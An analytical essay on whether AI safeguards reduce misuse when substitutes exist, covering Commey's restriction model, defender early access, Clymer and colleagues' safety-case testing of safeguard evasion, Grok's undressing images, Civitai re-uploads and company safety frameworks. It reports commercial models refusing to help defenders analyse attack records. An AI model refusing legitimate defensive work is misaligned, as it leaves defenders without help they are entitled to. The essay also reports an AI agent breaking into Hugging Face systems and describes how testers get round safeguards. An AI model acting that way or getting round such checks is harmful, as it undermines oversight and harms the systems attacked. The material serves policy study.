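Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, provides a mathematical model of how a restriction affects different groups. Commey compares keeping an AI model behind controlled access with releasing its weights, so the results concern the whole package of external safeguards, not any single one. There are three groups:

- sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who can steal a model, copy it or buy access through intermediaries
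- defenders spread across many organisations, often with little money
- opportunists, who will misuse a capable model if it is easy to get but won't go to much trouble for one

While the restriction lasts, each sophisticated attacker or defender waits a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes a constant rate, written λ, which means that someone still waiting after a year is as likely to find a substitute in the following month as someone who has just started. The probability of having one by time t is then

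1 − e^(−λt),

and the average wait is 1/λ. Rates for separate routes add up. If theft, copying and rival releases each have a rate of 0.3 a year, the total is 0.9 and the average wait is about 13 months. Closing one route would lengthen it to 20 months.

For illustration, Commey assumes rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, 0.70 for defenders and close to zero for opportunists. These rates are not estimated from data. They give the following results after one year.

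| | Average wait | Already have a substitute | Would gain access from an open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 13 months | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 17 months | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunists | Very long | Almost none | Almost all |

On these figures, the restriction delays defenders about four and a half months longer than it delays the attackers it was meant to stop. An open release would also give new access to a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. That advantage is fragile because the model may not be equally useful to both groups. Over one year, attackers gain more from the release if the model is less than 78% as useful to defenders as to attackers.

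Counting opportunists makes release much harder to justify. Suppose a given amount of capability does as much harm with sophisticated attackers as it prevents with defenders. After one year, the release adds 0.50 units of protection and 0.39 units of harm from sophisticated attackers. That leaves a margin of 0.11, so the release reduces total harm only if opportunists as a group would do less than 11% as much damage as sophisticated attackers with the same capability. The benefit must also outweigh any lasting harm from being unable to recall the weights.

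Restricting a model helps most when it stops many opportunists from attacking, sophisticated attackers have few alternatives, and key defenders can still get access. It does the most damage when attackers already have a substitute and defenders don't. Withholding the model then doesn't hinder those attackers, and its only security benefits are keeping out opportunists and avoiding harm that recalling the model later could not undo.

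Commey also ranked four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it came out best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with removable safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for chosen defenders, then open release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey acknowledges that these percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. They depend on how widely the assumptions are allowed to vary. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The starting assumptions also favour openness, because they give open weights with safeguards more than four times the general benefits of controlled access.

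Controlled access won in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% in the highest quarter. It won in 25.3% of combinations in the quarter where attackers got substitutes most slowly, and in 12.9% in the quarter where they got them fastest. In this model, then, the number of opportunists and the harm they do affect the case for restriction more than how quickly sophisticated attackers get substitutes.

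The treatment of opportunists is also one of the weaker points of Commey's model. A rate near zero means that they have practically no substitutes, which no longer looks right for hacking, since Britain's cyber agency has seen attackers use cheap open models. If many opportunists can already download a good enough model, restricting a better one prevents less of their misuse than Commey's figures imply.

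Another assumption is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But when a rival company publishes a model's weights, both groups can download them on the same day. If this is the main way substitutes arrive, attackers' head start shrinks to the extra time defenders need to put the model to use. Large organisations, criminal or not, can do this faster because they can afford the hardware.

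### Defenders who have to wait

A case from July 2026 shows how a safeguard can delay a defender. Hugging Face, the company that runs the model-sharing site, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its systems. Its staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands and exploits. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis. OpenAI's investigation found that the main driver of the break-in was one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

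So the attacking model had loose safeguards, while the defenders' first choice had strict ones. But Hugging Face did not say which commercial models refused or how much time it lost, and one incident can't show how often this happens. The company found a substitute model, as a blocked attacker might have done. It recommended keeping safeguards on commercial models and having a tested open-weight model ready for emergencies.

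Verification schemes can shorten the wait for defenders who apply before they need help. A defender who gets into Anthropic's basic tier within its target time waits at most two days, compared with an average of 17 months in Commey's example. Two days is still too long during an attack that may be over within hours. Defenders whom Anthropic rejects, or who don't know about the scheme, have to find another model.

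Most countries lack the computing power to train an advanced model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions with suitable chips in only 30 countries. Organisations elsewhere can adapt an open-weight model to run on ordinary servers, but without one they must use a weaker model or send their data to a foreign company. Gomes expects severe restrictions on open-weight models to deepen that dependence and push users towards unofficial channels and providers outside Western regulation, where oversight is weaker.

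Gomes's argument about dependence is convincing, and although it is mainly about national capacity, it also applies to defenders. A hospital that can't legally send patient records abroad may be unable to use a foreign AI service to investigate a break-in, even if the provider is willing to help.

Gomes's evidence that restrictions displace risk is weaker. It includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips past US export controls, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These findings show that people evaded restrictions, but not how many obeyed them, so we can't tell from them whether the restrictions reduced risk overall. An employee's use of a banned chatbot to write a report is also poor evidence of how an attacker would behave.

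Restricting closed models may encourage defenders to rely on open ones, which attackers can use too. This is a reason for developers to give legitimate defenders quick access to closed models, but not necessarily to release their strongest models to everyone.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can try to delay attackers without delaying defenders by giving chosen defenders access first. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities. Anthropic gave chosen defenders access first through Project Glasswing, and Z.ai initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3.

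Early access creates a head start only if defenders finish putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the yearly rate at which chosen defenders finish, λ the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the early-access period in years. In Commey's model, the probability that a typical defender finishes in time is

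μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first part is the chance that the defender would finish before the attacker if there were no deadline, and the second part accounts for the deadline. The table uses Commey's illustrative rate for attackers, 0.95 a year. Commey assumes that defenders finish at a rate of 2.5 a year, or in about five months on average. The last column shows the results if defenders take two years on average instead.

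| Early-access period | Defenders average five months | Defenders average two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 32% | 7% |
| 6 months | 60% | 18% |
| 12 months | 70% | 26% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 34% |

Faster deployment helps defenders more than a longer period of early access. Defenders who take five months on average to deploy have almost as good a chance of deploying in time with two months of early access as slow defenders have with unlimited early access. For the faster group, extending early access from six months to twelve raises that chance by only ten percentage points, because by then many attackers have found a substitute.

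Developers don't fully control the length of the period either. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, a closed developer that planned a year of early access gets much less. Axios reported Z.ai's limited release of GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026, and by mid-October Epoch AI was ranking it as an open-weight model, so Z.ai's partners had a head start of roughly two months. At Commey's illustrative rates, about a third of them would have finished in time.

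How many people the chosen defenders can protect matters as much as how fast they work. The 150 or so organisations that Anthropic added to Project Glasswing are a tiny share of those that attackers might target. A small group can still protect many others if its members make widely used software, since a fix to a popular browser protects everyone who installs it. Such a group can do much less for old or custom-built systems that only their owners understand.

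For the same reason, the number of flaws defenders find is a poor measure of success. A flaw remains dangerous until someone has written a fix, tested it and installed it on the affected machines. In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks reports of AI-discovered flaws and passes them to organisations that can act on them. Gold Eagle could speed up fixes, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly they followed.

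Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because the change to the code reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per release. Defenders who use early access to find flaws and publish many fixes could therefore give attackers more flaws to exploit, unless software makers also install fixes on users' machines sooner after publishing them.

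## Can the net effect of an AI safeguard be measured?

The earlier formula for net effect multiplied d, the number of displaced offences for each one prevented, by their relative harm. For AI safeguards, it helps to split d into two parts, the share of blocked users who switch to a substitute and how well the substitute works for them:

share of harm prevented = 1 − s × q × m,

where s now stands for the share of blocked users who switch, q is their success rate with the substitute relative to before, and m is the harm per success relative to before.

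| Blocked users | s | q | m | Change in their total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | Falls by 70% |
| Determined | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 | Falls by 14.5% |
| Determined, with a more harmful substitute | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.25 | Rises by about 7% |

These values are illustrations, not estimates. For the determined group, blocking increases total harm if each success with the substitute is more than 17% worse than a success before the block. For the casual group, it would have to be more than three times as bad.

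Real safeguards block both casual and determined users, and the average reduction depends on how much harm each group would have done. Suppose nine in ten blocked users are casual, but the determined tenth would have caused half the harm. The average reduction is 64% when weighted by number of users and 42% when weighted by harm, and the harm-weighted figure is the relevant one.

The formula covers only users whom the safeguard blocks. If a classifier stops 80% of misuse and the values for casual users apply to everyone it stops, total misuse falls by 56%. Deterring people who expect to be blocked would add to the benefit, and delaying defenders would reduce it.

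Small disagreements about the inputs matter a great deal because the formula multiplies them. If s ranges from 0.5 to 0.95, q from 0.5 to 0.9 and m from 0.8 to 1.25, the result can range from an 80% reduction to a 7% increase.

### Turning testers' effort into an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) sketch one for a hypothetical company whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count a project as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks.

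The company first asks experts to write a set of requests that such a project would involve. Paid testers then try to get useful answers from the guarded model. The company grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model would give). For each tester, this produces a curve relating time spent to requests fulfilled.

Bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the company tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty instead. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks. If that takes two days, a tester who would have lost three accounts has six days added to their time.

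The next step converts time into risk. Experts estimate how many attempts novices make each year, how long they are willing to persist, how their chance of success grows with time, and how much damage a success would do. Safeguards slow the project down. If a novice would need 30 days to get through the requests with the unguarded model, and evading the safeguards takes another 60, they reach the same chance of success after 90 days. Some will have given up by then. In symbols,

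yearly risk = attempts × damage per success × average chance of success,

where the average takes account of how long different novices persist. The company calculates this risk with the guarded model and without any AI assistant. The difference is the risk that the guarded model adds, and the company releases the model only if that is below a threshold it has chosen.

Testing continues after release. If the estimated risk approaches the threshold, the company has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one of the paper's simulations, three months passed between a complete failure of the safeguards and the risk crossing the threshold, so a month was enough. A month would be too slow for a harm that takes a few days and a handful of requests, and Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make for such cases.

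The argument largely leaves out users who leave the guarded model for other sources of help. It assumes that the number of attempts each year is fixed, and that novices send the guarded model the same requests in the same order as they would have sent the unguarded one, but spend more time evading the safeguards. Testers may use other AI models, but the answers they submit have to come from the guarded one. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and describe the calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

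To see how much a substitute can matter, suppose 100 novices a year start a harmful project and anyone who persists long enough succeeds.

| Route | Time needed | Novices willing to persist that long |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 months | 5 |
| Guarded model | 6 months | 15 |
| Open-weight model | 5 months | 20 |
| Same model as the guarded one, without safeguards | 3 months | 40 |

If the open-weight model did not exist, the safeguards would cut successes from 40 to 15. Because it does exist, novices would choose it over the guarded model, as it is a month quicker, and 20 would succeed. The safeguards would therefore prevent 20 successes instead of 25.

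Including the open-weight model only in the baseline would make the estimate less accurate. The company would count 20 successes without the guarded model and 15 with it, as if releasing the guarded model had stopped five people from using the open-weight one. To measure the net effect, the company would have to let each novice take the quickest route available, and the guarded model would then add no successes.

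Leaving out substitutes makes the guarded model look more dangerous than it is, which is cautious for the purpose Clymer and colleagues have in mind. But it also exaggerates how much harm the safeguards prevent, so it is not a cautious way to judge them.

### Grok and the limits on X

Evidence from actual use could replace some of these assumptions. Image tools are a good place to look for it, because people often post the results publicly.

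In late December 2025, users of the social media platform X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok's account on X posted the images publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. It estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images, including images of men and children.

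X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January. On 14 January, it announced further restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports figures from before and after the first limit. In a sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, the share had fallen below 10%. Verified users had generated 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards.

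These figures suggest a very large fall on X. If verified users kept generating images at their old rate and nobody subscribed to regain access, the total number of images fell by 78%. Combined with the change in content, that would mean about 96% fewer images of people in minimal attire. But AI Forensics did not test either assumption, and its first sample comes mostly from before the surge.

It is also unclear which measure caused the drop. The share had already fallen by the time X announced its restrictions on undressing. The subscription requirement could explain why there were fewer images, but it would change their content this much only if paying users wanted very different pictures. X may have tightened Grok's safeguards before announcing it. Interest could also have faded on its own, since the surge began after Elon Musk shared an image of himself in a bikini. Meanwhile, French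 authorities had opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok.

Users who lost access on X had a substitute from the same company. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app still generated images without a subscription. Grok's website and app produced far more explicit images, including full nudity, than its account on X did. Conger and colleagues confirm that the later restrictions did not cover the website or app.

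This proves that a substitute existed, but not that people moved to it. AI Forensics and the magazine *Wired* had reported explicit images from Grok's website on 7 January, before X introduced either limit. AI Forensics also examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that most of the content involved nudity or sex, but one sample can't show whether such use increased. Estimating s requires knowing how many users blocked on X began making these images on the app or website, and only xAI is likely to have that information.

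The value of m is just as uncertain. On X, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to other people's posts, so a victim could find the image under her own photograph, where her followers could see it. An image made privately on the app may never reach her or anyone she knows, but it may be much more explicit. Moving people from X to the app could therefore reduce or increase the harm per image.

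The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* points out that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which have basic safeguards against sexual images, have been far less visibly abused at scale than Grok. This comparison between companies is some evidence that basic safeguards work. However, ChatGPT and Nano Banana do not reply to strangers' posts on a social network, so any abuse would be harder to see. *Grok'd* also found that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse on X, which is a reason to weight s by harm instead of counting each person equally.

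### Civitai and the copied models

Civitai is a website where people share models for generating images. Many of these are adapters, small files that adjust a general model to produce a particular style or person. Wagner and Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that in January 2025, Civitai had tagged 33,804 adapters as imitating real people, about 15% of all adapters on the site.

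In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws. The technology news site 404 Media expected the ban to hamper the making of non-consensual pornography "at least temporarily" (*Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Its article *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models. The difference from Wagner and Cetinic's earlier count may reflect growth or a broader definition.

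Civitai gave uploaders a short grace period before removing their models. Volunteers used that time to copy models to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. 404 Media compared the deleted models with the volunteers' index and found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that a few users had uploaded much of the material, and that Hugging Face removed some but not all of the models that journalists reported to it.

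About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared, but the share of harm that returned may be different. The count is a minimum, because it leaves out private copies and models missing from the index. The harm also depends on how popular the re-uploaded models were. Suppose the most popular tenth of the models accounted for half of all downloads. The re-uploads could then replace half of the original use if the volunteers copied those models first, but only about a tenth if they copied models at random.

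A copied file works as well as the original, so q is close to 1 for anyone who finds it. The unknown is s, the share of would-be users who go looking. Those who had already downloaded a model did not need to look, since Civitai could not delete files from their computers. The ban could do more to protect people whose likeness nobody had yet turned into a model, because anyone who made one could no longer share it on the best-known site. But a few months later, people used Grok to digitally undress someone from a single photograph, without an adapter. A count of re-uploaded adapters would miss that change of method.

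A larger study, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), identified 23,947 image models on eight sites whose descriptions advertised uses that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. It found a large spike on 24 April 2025, when an archive with no published content policy added models from Civitai. Civitai had tightened its rules the previous day, before its ban on real people, so the spike seems at first to show a mass move away from the site.

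Copying describes this better than migration, the term Wang and colleagues use. The archive's models are all copies from other sites, and the number of new prohibited models on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. The stricter rules may have had little effect on what people uploaded. Or Civitai may have deleted many uploads before the researchers collected their data, which ran to May 2026, in which case the monthly figures include only the models that remained.

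The study found that 997 of the archive's 8,318 models (12%) had disappeared from Civitai but were still available. This count is useful, but it doesn't show what share of removed models remained available, because the 12% is a share of the archive's collection. It also provides little evidence about the ban on models of real people, because only 935 of all the models in the study imitated them.

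### Better comparisons

Both cases lack a good estimate of what would have happened without the safeguard. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, made such an estimate for two events in spring 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed a bill against non-consensual sexual images, including fakes. A week later, MrDeepfakes, a leading site for such fakes, closed.

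The researchers used a method called synthetic control to study three other sites. For each site, they combined the ordinary pornography sections into a weighted average that had followed the same path as the section for fakes before the bill passed, then used it to predict activity in the section for fakes had the bill not passed. On one site, the section for fakes received 737 more posts a week than predicted. To check whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if it had been the affected one. None of the 26 usable comparisons departed as far from its prediction, relative to how closely the prediction had fit before the bill passed.

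Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mostly moved activity elsewhere. The study shows that fakes did not decline on the three sites, but displacement is not the only explanation for the increase. AI image tools were improving, which would raise the number of fakes without affecting ordinary pornography. On the site with 737 extra posts, the increase began in mid-March, before either event. MrDeepfakes had received only 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Its users cannot account for most of the increase unless they became much more active after moving or the two sites' posts are not comparable.

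A company could create a better comparison by introducing a safeguard in stages. Suppose it tightens its screening of scam messages in German first and in French three months later. If monthly fraud reports in the meantime fall from 1,000 to 900 among German speakers and from 1,000 to 960 among French speakers, the estimated effect is 60 fewer reports a month, because reports fell by 40 among French speakers without the change. Dividing users by language has an advantage over dividing them by country, because scammers and their victims often live in different countries.

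Displacement can still bias this estimate. Suppose reports would have fallen to 940 in both groups without the new screening, but scammers who could no longer write in German found 20 more French-speaking victims. The screening prevented 40 frauds against German speakers and added 20 against French speakers, for a net reduction of 20, but the comparison would show a reduction of 60. With more languages, the company could introduce the screening in a random order and check whether fraud rises most in the languages that the same scammers are likely to use.

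Introducing a safeguard in stages also leaves some people less protected for a while. This is easier to justify when a company isn't sure the stricter version is worth its false alarms, or can't introduce it everywhere at once. A staged introduction would be unacceptable for a safeguard against biological weapons.

Even careful analysis of a change over time may not show whether an intervention had an effect. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking in a Large-Scale Dark Web CSAM* (2026), a study of warnings about child sexual abuse material (CSAM), tested whether a campaign changed how often warnings were triggered, after allowing for the existing trend. The odds of a warning being triggered fell by 8%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 25% fall to a 13% rise.

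### Following people, files and victims

Companies could estimate s more directly by checking whether users banned from one service join another. Suppose one company bans 1,000 people, and a rival finds that 200 of them already had accounts with it and another 60 open one within a month. At most 6% have newly switched to the rival, since the 200 were already there. Some of the 60 might have joined without the ban, so the companies also need a comparison group, which threat reports lack. Users whom the first company has flagged but not yet reviewed could serve as one. If 2% of them join the rival in the same month, the ban accounts for about four of the six percentage points.

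Matching people this way is intrusive. The companies would have to compare phone numbers, payment details or similar information, and even if they encrypted it, an innocent person mistakenly banned by one company could lose access to several. Files are easier to follow because each has a digital fingerprint that doesn't identify anyone. Wang and colleagues recommend that model-sharing sites exchange the fingerprints of models they remove, which would help them find copies as well as count them. Neither method covers the private use of open-weight models, which Casper and colleagues also describe as hard to track.

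Counting victims can capture misuse that moves to another model, because a fraud victim loses money whichever model the fraudster used. Surveys, police reports and bank losses can therefore include harm that no AI company sees. Victim counts also avoid treating every request as equally important, since 50 requests for fake images might all target one colleague or each target a different classmate.

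Victim counts can miss a safeguard's effect because most crime has causes other than the guarded model. If the model contributes to 5% of fraud and the safeguard eliminates half of that, total fraud falls by only 2.5%. A seasonal change or a new bank rule could easily hide that decline. Victim counts work better for harms that depend heavily on AI, such as fake sexual images, but many victims never learn that an image exists.

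The weighted displacement quotient could combine some of these measurements. In the formula, harm traced to the guarded model would replace crime in the protected area, and harm traced to its most likely substitutes would replace crime in the surrounding area. A similar harm that the safeguard could not affect would serve as the control. Suppose incidents involving the guarded model fall from 100 to 40 and those involving the substitutes rise from 200 to 230, while the control stays the same. The quotient is 30 ÷ −60, or −0.5, so the increase among the substitutes offsets half of the reduction. Weighting each incident by its severity would also account for m.

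For Grok, only the first half of this calculation is known, and only roughly. For Civitai, dividing 5,000 re-uploads by 50,000 deletions, counted as a negative change, gives −0.1, but this measures files, not images or victims. The quotient also depends on attributing misuse to the right model, and investigators often can't tell which model produced a scam message or an image.

### Private use and rare disasters

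Measuring misuse more accurately can harm people. Counting the sexual images users make on a private app requires examining private conversations, and storing the images would further violate the people in them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts and usernames without collecting any images, and withheld the names of two of the sites to avoid sending them visitors. These precautions were sensible, but they limited what the researchers could learn about how severe the misuse was. Providers that promise not to keep their customers' data face a similar conflict.

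The most serious harms are the hardest to measure because they almost never happen. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1% a year and a safeguard cuts it to 0.5%. The chance of going ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90% without the safeguard and 95% with it. These chances are so close that a decade without a catastrophe would provide very little evidence about whether the safeguard worked, even though halving the risk would be a large benefit.

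For such harms, researchers have to estimate the parts of the formula separately. Laboratory trials like those described earlier can estimate q if they include a group that uses the best available substitute. There is no similar experiment for s, because trial volunteers are not trying to cause a catastrophe. Researchers must therefore estimate s from expert judgement or from less serious misuse, whose perpetrators may give up more easily.

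## Is a safeguard worth keeping when rival models lack it?

How much harm a company's safeguard prevents depends partly on its rivals. If a blocked misuser can get the same help elsewhere within minutes, the safeguard may prevent almost none. Honest customers still face false alarms and identity checks, and the company still pays for the computing power that monitoring uses. OpenAI's newest monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival without such a system could spend that money on a better or cheaper model.

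### The marginal-risk argument

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, argues that analysts should judge open-weight models by their marginal risk. This is the risk a model adds to what people could already do with existing technology, closed models or some other point of comparison. The paper sets out six steps for estimating it:

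1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open-weight models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to it.
5. Consider how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor's team applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. An incomplete study can't show on its own that open-weight models increased the risk, but that doesn't mean the risk is low.

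The paper's two examples led to different conclusions. People had long made fake sexual images with Photoshop, but non-experts could make them much more easily with open-weight models that users had adapted to depict a specific person. These images had already harmed real people. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too.

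If a rival's unguarded model is just as good, costs the same and is easy to find, everyone a safeguard blocks can switch to it with no loss. The safeguard then prevents no harm, and its false alarms drive some honest customers to the rival as well. It may even increase harm by sending misusers to a company that doesn't monitor accounts. On these assumptions, removing the safeguard would make the world slightly safer.

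Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that the industry has no common standard for open-weight releases, so one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

The argument is valid, but its assumptions are rarely all true. Some blocked misusers give up, as some customers of attack-for-hire sites seem to have done, and others settle for a worse model. A company that wants to rely on the argument should therefore have to show that its blocked users really do switch, and that switching hardly hinders them. This is very hard to measure, as the cases of Grok and Civitai showed.

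A judgement about marginal risk can also go out of date. The low estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The estimate may have been right in 2024, but Britain's cyber agency has since seen attackers use open-weight models, so a company that based a permanent decision on it would need to reconsider.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate, as the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 warned. Suppose every company promises that a new model will raise the risk of some harm by no more than 5% above the level existing models have already created. Because each release raises the baseline for the next, ten releases that all keep this promise could raise the risk to 1.63 times its original level (1.05^10 = 1.63), and 20 could raise it to 2.65 times.

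A fixed baseline avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, uses one in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which concerns models that can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic suggests judging the need for those experts as if the best AI models were still those of 2023, so a rival's dangerous release in 2026 would not make the next model look safer. But a fixed baseline measures how dangerous AI has become, not how much harm one company's safeguard can still prevent, so it doesn't answer the marginal-risk argument by itself.

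### Three equal providers

Suppose three companies offer equally good models at the same price. Each model has 100 misusers, and each misuser does one unit of harm. A safeguard stops all misuse of the model it protects. Of the people it blocks, 10% give up and the other 90% search until they find an unguarded model, if one exists.

| Companies with the safeguard | Harm that remains | Harm prevented by adding the latest safeguard |
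|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | – |
| 1 | 290 | 10 |
| 2 | 280 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 280 |

All three companies' safeguards are identical, but the first one added prevents 10 units of harm and the last prevents 280. The last company doesn't deserve most of the credit, because its safeguard would have prevented only 10 units without the other two. Once all three companies have the safeguard, removing it from any one of them brings back 280 units.

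Now suppose that each safeguard burdens honest users as much as 50 units of harm would. A company that wants to do the most good shouldn't add the safeguard alone, because it would prevent only 10 units of harm. But if the other two companies already have it, adding it prevents 280 units. Together, the three safeguards prevent 300 units and impose a burden equal to 150. If each company considers only the marginal effect of its own safeguard, none will go first, so they could end up with no safeguards even though all of them would prefer a world with three.

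The result changes if more misusers are casual. If 60% of blocked users give up instead of 10%, the first safeguard prevents 60 units, the second prevents another 60 and the third prevents 180. The first company should then add its safeguard even if nobody follows, because 60 is more than 50. Whether a lone safeguard is worthwhile can therefore depend on how many misusers are willing to look for another model, and companies don't know that number.

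An open-weight model limits how much harm the three companies can prevent together. Suppose misusers can also download a free model that is half as useful to them, and that 90% of them do so once all three companies have safeguards. They then do 135 units of harm, and the last safeguard prevents 145 units instead of 280. If the free model is as useful to them as the companies' models, they do 270 units and the last safeguard prevents only 10. The marginal-risk argument is then correct for all three companies at once. Even a safeguard that all three adopt would therefore lose most of its benefit as open-weight models caught up.

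If these companies all want to reduce total harm, each needs only good evidence that the others will keep their safeguards. But a company that cares mainly about revenue can gain by going without a safeguard when its two rivals have them, because it can attract the misusers they block and honest customers tired of false alarms. Reassurance about its rivals won't persuade that company to add a safeguard, so somebody would have to require one or make going without it expensive.

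### What companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguard requirements for a dangerous capability if another leading developer releases a system with that kind of capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce that risk. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

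These conditions prevent OpenAI from copying the least careful company, but they could still allow its safeguards to weaken in stages until they were only slightly stronger than those of the developer with the weakest safeguards that OpenAI chose to respond to. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 90% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could then drop to 51% if doing so would hardly change overall risk. If another company later released a model that blocked 20%, OpenAI could drop to 21% on the same grounds.

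Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. In his commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman thinks the framework as a whole isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. This also weakens the clause, because outsiders can't easily check whether one company's safeguards are more protective than another's if neither has stated how well they must work.

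When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose, whether or not the clause's special conditions are met. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework, saying it no longer suited the systems the company was building. The clause may therefore change.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It replaced that commitment with a less strict policy on 24 February 2026. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

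Anthropic calls this a collective action problem in its policy. If a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is about pausing development, not about misusers who switch models. Pausing could take a company out of the lead altogether, whereas a classifier that blocks bioweapon requests has a much smaller commercial cost.

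The policy reflects that difference. Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic still plans to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. But it no longer makes an unconditional promise to meet the standard it thinks the whole industry needs. For its most capable models, the current policy contains these commitments about competitors.

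| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every competitor | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with similar models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them overall, and to delay until it can |
| One competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
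| A competitor is close behind or ahead and has weak safety measures | No specific commitment, though it would strongly consider a pause |

The second row would solve the problem of the three well-meaning companies, since each could promise to keep its safeguards as long as the others did. But Anthropic judges for itself whether the evidence about competitors is strong enough. Özcan and colleagues found that outsiders could not verify whether companies had implemented their safety frameworks or whether the frameworks worked. Without that evidence, companies that are all willing to cooperate could still end up in the last row.

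The commitments may soon matter in practice. They apply to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, which it ties to a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic did not think that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had met it.

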